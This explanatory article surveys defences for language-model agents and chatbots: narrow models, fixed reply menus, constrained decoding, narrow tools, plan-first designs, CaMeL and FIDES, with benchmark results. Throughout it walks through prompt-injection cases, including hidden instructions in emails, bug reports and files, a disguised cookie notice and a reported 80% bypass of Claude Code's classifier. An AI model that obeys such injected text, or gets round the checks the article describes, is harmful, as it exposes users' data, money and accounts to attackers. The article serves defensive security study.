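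The researchers stress that their puzzle is contrived and that many real systems learn well from narrow data. Software for self-driving cars, for instance, doesn't need training on a large body of general text first. The experiment shows that broad training can be necessary for some tasks, but it doesn't show that taking orders is one of them.

### What an ordering bot needs to know

Suppose a customer writes to a restaurant's ordering bot, "Same as last time but no onions, and is there anything my son can eat? He can't have nuts." The bot has to connect "last time" with an earlier order, apply "no onions" to the right dish, and understand that the customer is asking for a dish without nuts for the son. Language models learn to do this from text on all kinds of subjects. A developer can put the menu and ingredient list in the prompt, but the model must already be able to understand the request.

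Whether that ability can exist without the others depends on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A model's skills may be a large collection of separate mechanisms, and developers should then be able to move the few they need into a small model. But if the skills all come from a single general method, it could be hard to make a narrow model as good at its task as a general one.

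The removal experiments give some support to the first view, since models lost virology or medicine and kept nearly everything else. However, filtering, unlearning and gradient routing all work as denylists, which remove the subjects someone names and keep the rest. Roland and colleagues separated at most 20 subjects, all of them topics in children's stories, and the general part of their model always stayed on. A restaurant wants the reverse, a model that can talk about food and do nothing else, and none of these experiments produced one.

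A restaurant could still use a model that lacks some of the abilities it doesn't need. Programming looks like a good candidate for removal, because it has a distinctive notation and taking orders doesn't require it. GRAM removed Lisp from a model that had also learned other programming languages. Arithmetic is a worse candidate, because the bot needs it when customers split bills. Writing poems and giving personal advice use the same words and much the same skills as polite conversation, so removing those abilities would probably damage the bot. A restaurant also can't pretrain a model itself, so it would need a vendor to offer one without programming, and vendors have so far had more reason to sell everyone the same general model.

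Many orders may not require conversation. A small model can mark the words in a message that name a dish, a quantity or a change, and ordinary software can look them up and send a prewritten reply. If Chipotle's spokeswoman was right that Pepper does not use generative AI, Pepper may work somewhat like this. Such a bot can't write Python, but it also can't answer the question about the son unless a developer planned for it. The restaurant can pass questions like that to an employee. If it passes them to a general model instead, the customer can ask that model for Python.

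## Limits on what a model's output can cause

A restaurant that uses a general model can assume that customers will sometimes mislead it, and build the surrounding software so that a misled model can do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs of this kind. All six require that once a model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. They differ in how much freedom they leave the model.

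### A fixed menu of replies

In the strictest design, the developers write every reply in advance and the model only chooses among them. A shop's bot might be able to send a link to the customer's last order or directions to the page for changing a password. Ordinary software sends the chosen reply, so the customer never reads text the model wrote. Lampson's masking rule similarly had the customer set the bill before the service ran.

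With *N* possible replies, one turn can carry at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so a menu of 64 replies carries 6 bits. A model that writes 300 tokens freely, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to

300 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 4,980 bits.

Real sentences carry much less information, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense, but 300 tokens are easily enough for a short Python program. Sending 4,980 bits through the menu would take 830 turns, and the customer and the model would need to share a code.

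A reply that carries only a few bits of information can still do harm. If one of the 64 replies confirms a refund, a customer only has to persuade the model to choose it. The company should include only replies it would be willing to send to anybody, or have ordinary software check the order records before any other reply is sent.

The menu also restricts honest customers, who get no useful answer to a question the developers didn't foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that a similar design for managing files moves most of the work into writing the predefined commands and loses most of the language model's usefulness.

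### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding lets the model write its own output but forces that output to fit a formal grammar. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability of a permitted token is

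*p*(*t*) / (the sum of *p*(*u*) over all *u* in *A*).

*Taming Large Language Models via Scripted Interactions* (Scotti, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting a model's output to a plain "yes" or "no", or to a database query with correct syntax. Developers can do this by setting the probability of every disallowed token to zero. The limit doesn't depend on the model's training, because a token with zero probability can't appear, whatever the user writes.

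Scotti and colleagues caution that restricting a model's output to a grammar guarantees the output's structure but not its soundness. Suppose a customer asks whether a sauce contains nuts, and the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". Without the grammar, the model might give a 97% probability to an answer beginning "It depends", 2% to "no" and 1% to "yes". With the grammar, the probabilities of "no" and "yes" are rescaled to total 100%, so the model answers "no" two times out of three.

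A valid form can also contain text whose content is unrestricted. Suppose the grammar describes an order with a dish from a list of 64, a quantity from 1 to 20, and a note to the kitchen of up to 50 tokens. The dish carries 6 bits and the quantity about 4, but the note can carry about 830, almost 99% of the total. The grammar accepts a few lines of Python in the note as well as "no onions". If the bot shows customers the completed form, they can read the Python. If another language model processes the notes, one of them can contain a prompt injection. The restaurant could replace the note with tick boxes for common changes, but then some customers couldn't ask for what they want.

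### Tools with narrow permissions

An agent can be allowed to write anything if its tools can do little harm. A restaurant might give its bot a tool that can add at most 20 portions of a dish to an order, and no tool for issuing refunds. If the software takes the customer's account number from the login instead of from the model, no conversation can get the bot to open another customer's order.

Narrow tools make some legitimate work awkward. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies and may include only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. If the agent can run any Python code, it can invent an entry and write it to the file. If its only tool for writing fetches an entry from DBLP and saves it in one step, it can't add invented entries, but it also can't use code to sort the results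 or pick out the earliest.

Their solution resembles the object-capability languages. The agent writes a program in Haskell, a language whose types can record what a program is permitted to do. Only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create a value of the type "trusted entry", and the function that writes to the file accepts only values of that type. The agent can sort and filter entries freely. Before the program runs, Haskell's type checker rejects it if it breaks the rule.

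Permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, as Safe-Tcl's developers warned in the 1990s. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that may only search for and move files. A prompt injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. A permission can also allow more than its name suggests. Willison (2026) describes an attack on an agent made by the data company Snowflake. The agent could run a command for displaying files without human approval. The shell allowed other programs to run inside that command, and the attackers used this to install malicious software.

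### Plans made before the model reads untrusted text

A looser design lets the agent use many tools but has it choose the steps before it reads anything an attacker could have written. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The model plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing John Doe, and ordinary software carries them out. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't change the recipient or add a step.

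*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses such agents formally and also concludes that an injection can't add an action to a fixed plan. The injection can only make an answer wrong, but the plan then uses that answer. In one of the paper's examples, an injection causes a model to copy private notes into a reply, which the plan sends.

Many tasks also can't be planned this way. Someone who asks an assistant to do everything on a to-do list wants it to read the list before deciding on the steps.

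In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two language models to process untrusted text without letting it influence the plan. He recounts the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model talks to the user and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels such as "email summary 1", which the privileged model can use to refer to the answers without reading them.

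### CaMeL and an email to Bob

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, extends Willison's design. In an example that Willison works through, a user asks the assistant to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind Bob of a meeting the next day. The privileged model reads only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program has three steps:

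1. Fetch the user's last email.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's address in it, and accept only an answer in the form of an email address.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

An interpreter written for CaMeL runs the program and records where every value came from. The last email came from outside, so the interpreter labels both the email and the address taken from it as untrusted. Before the third step, the interpreter checks a policy that allows the program to send email only to a trusted recipient. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

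Suppose an attacker wrote the last email and hid an instruction in it to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model may follow the instruction. In Willison's original design, the reminder would then go to the attacker, a flaw he says he hadn't noticed. In CaMeL, the policy check blocks the reminder even if neither model detects the attack, because the address is unknown and came from an untrusted source.

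CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, though they are records attached to data rather than unforgeable references. Each label lists a value's sources and the people who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy is a Python function that receives the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The trusted computing base includes the interpreter, the policies and the labels, but not the quarantined model. The privileged model still has to turn the user's request into the right program.

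### How much work CaMeL gets done

Researchers usually test such agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. It measures how many tasks an agent completes and how many hidden instructions it carries out. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs, about half as many as with the policies off.

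They also worked out which part of the design stopped which attacks. In 97 of 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never involve, such as a payment when the user had asked for a summary. Making the plan first generally defeats these attacks. In the other 47, the attacker could succeed by changing a value the plan already used, so the defence depended on the policies.

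Two attacks of the first kind unexpectedly worked when the policies were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. This program was in effect a small interpreter, and the attacker could choose which tools it called by writing instructions in the file.

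CaMeL has completed even fewer tasks in wider tests. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on seven kinds of agent but completed 31.0% of the tasks. It completed none of the tasks for the three agents handling shopping, daily errands and the programming site GitHub, because the privileged model couldn't fully plan those tasks in advance. CaMeL also uses more computing power. For the median AgentDojo task, it needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

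Planning in advance is hardest for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write plans with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction. An attacker couldn't add steps to a plan but could influence which branch the agent took. In one demonstration, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to the attacker's website. A policy is little help here, because "click at this point" has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

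CaMeL's record of where data came from also has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. If a step changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is not low. But CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the step runs. Schneider's theorem about monitors predicts this difficulty. Garby and colleagues built a small language with a machine-checked proof that its labels allow no such leak. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL running without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

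In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program had explicitly marked the file as trusted, since the agent couldn't do the task otherwise. Garby and colleagues think no system that tracks the flow of information can solve this case, because someone has to judge whether the text describes a genuine bill.

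Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks each tool call separately, so it has no natural way to express a rule such as "every security alert must be closed before the agent finishes". An addition to CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before the plan runs. This works because CaMeL's version of Python leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

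### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), makes planning more flexible by letting the model choose one action at a time and learn some of the results before choosing the next. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software hides it in a variable. The model can ask to read the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted text, which the policies forbid for some actions.

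An agent can often do its job when its planning model learns only the answer to a narrow question about untrusted text. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails and put any meeting request in the calendar. A quarantined model reads the emails and tells the planning model only whether they contain a request. A policy can allow untrusted text to have that much influence. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a separate variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without showing it to the planning model. An attacker who wrote one of the emails might add a false meeting to the calendar but can't make the agent send an email. Costa and colleagues' labels can record whether a value is a yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text, so a policy can permit the first two and forbid free text.

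The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when they were not under attack. In a separate test with attacks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without policies, and none succeeded against either agent with policies.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
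| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to the policies, except on travel tasks, where the policies hardly affected the ordinary agent and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel figure to 68%. A better model won't recover all the lost performance, because many banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent.

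### What companies had adopted by late 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers bug reports on GitHub. One report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The model may follow the instruction and read the file, but the software labels the contents private and blocks the agent from posting a comment while it holds private data. Microsoft advises developers to skip FIDES if their agent has no powerful tools, because the worst such an agent can do is give a wrong answer.

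Microsoft and GitHub also added opt-in experimental support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* acknowledges that this support enforces policies for only some of the tools on GitHub's own server and doesn't yet cover servers run by others. Its example of a business assistant shows how the labels work. Priya has emailed Alex some unpublished sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to know them yet, has emailed Alex to ask for them. If Alex's agent reads both emails, only people who could read both may read its reply. The permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco by itself.

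Google uses somewhat different checks. UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google's platform for business agents compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language. These rules are easier to write than CaMeL's Python functions, but interpreting them can introduce mistakes that comparing labels can't. In Workspace Studio, where people automate office tasks, Google requires the owner's approval before an automated task can send sensitive data outside the company. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

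Neither of Microsoft's announcements reports how many developers had turned on FIDES or how many legitimate tasks it blocked in real use. The evidence for its usefulness still comes from benchmarks.

### Lost tasks, neglected policies and tired users

Defenders of these designs think the benchmarks exaggerate how much the designs reduce an agent's usefulness. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that such defences have reduced the share of completed AgentDojo tasks by up to 30%, but point out that the comparison is with an agent that may do anything without asking. In practice, companies don't trust such an agent and have a person approve its important actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals needed to finish the same tasks. They cut that number by a factor of up to 1.9 by telling FIDES's planning model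 about the policies so that it could avoid breaking them.

This correction is fair for an office assistant whose owner is at the keyboard. Some of the saving comes from asking users to approve a source once instead of each action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can declare the email trusted and let the agent do all ten. A user who does this without reading the email carefully has approved whatever an attacker put in it.

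The policies are a longer-term problem because, as CaMeL's developers concede, users have to write them and keep them up to date. Java's Security Manager failed partly because hardly anyone would do this. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) generated policies for the applications in three benchmarks and needed an average of 120 per application in one and about 150 in another. If a developer forgets to label a tool, Microsoft's version of FIDES treats that tool's data as trusted and public. This default keeps existing agents working, but it gives the labels the weakness of a denylist, which doesn't restrict anything left off it. Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse the default.

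Willison worries that people who get too many approval requests will say yes to everything, and Microsoft, which sells agents that ask for approval, says the practice "erodes vigilance". People may also be unable to judge what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that file commands are hard for most users to understand, and that an attacker could easily make a harmful one look safe.

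By default, a classifier determines what Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, may do. In August 2026, Willison described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it got past the classifier 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked Claude from doing so.

### When the product is free text

CaMeL and FIDES are designed to protect an honest user from dangers in emails, files and web pages. With a restaurant's bot, the user can be the source of the problem, for example by asking it to write Python. CaMeL would treat that request as trusted and plan how to fulfil it. Asking for the user's approval would be pointless, because the user made the request.

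Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this situation in their example of a furniture shop's chatbot. They conclude that the largest problem is keeping the model on the subject of furniture, since a screenshot of anything else can embarrass the company. In one of their designs, the model turns the customer's request into a database search, and the software then deletes the customer's message. If a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the model writes the quote from the search results alone. This works well for prices and opening hours, but not for a question such as which sofa would suit a small room with two cats, because a useful answer depends on what the customer wrote.

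For open questions, a limit outside the model can distinguish an answer about burritos from one about Python only by judging what the text means. Both answers use the same tools, or none, and an information-flow system would give both the same labels. A grammar could ban the symbols common in code, but the model could still explain the program in ordinary sentences or write a poem. So the shop has to use a classifier or rely on the model's training. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a classifier that gives one verdict per message may let through an irrelevant question attached to a relevant one.

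The company can still limit the damage. It can keep passwords and private data out of the prompt, so that no conversation can reveal them. Agents that run code often need an access key for some service, but the code doesn't have to contain it. Willison describes Deno Sandbox, a product that gives the code a placeholder instead. When the code contacts an approved service, a program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. An attacker who takes over the code can't steal the key, but can misuse the service while in control.

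Limits on length and spending also help less than they seem to. Nik Kale estimated in CIO that a simple program takes more than 2,000 tokens. A cap of 300 tokens per reply would cut it off, but a customer could ask for it in seven parts. A daily limit per customer works only if customers have to log in, because otherwise they can start again. A monthly budget protects the company from a large bill, but if people use it up on other tasks, the bot stops taking orders too. Someone who wants one short script a day would probably stay under all three limits.
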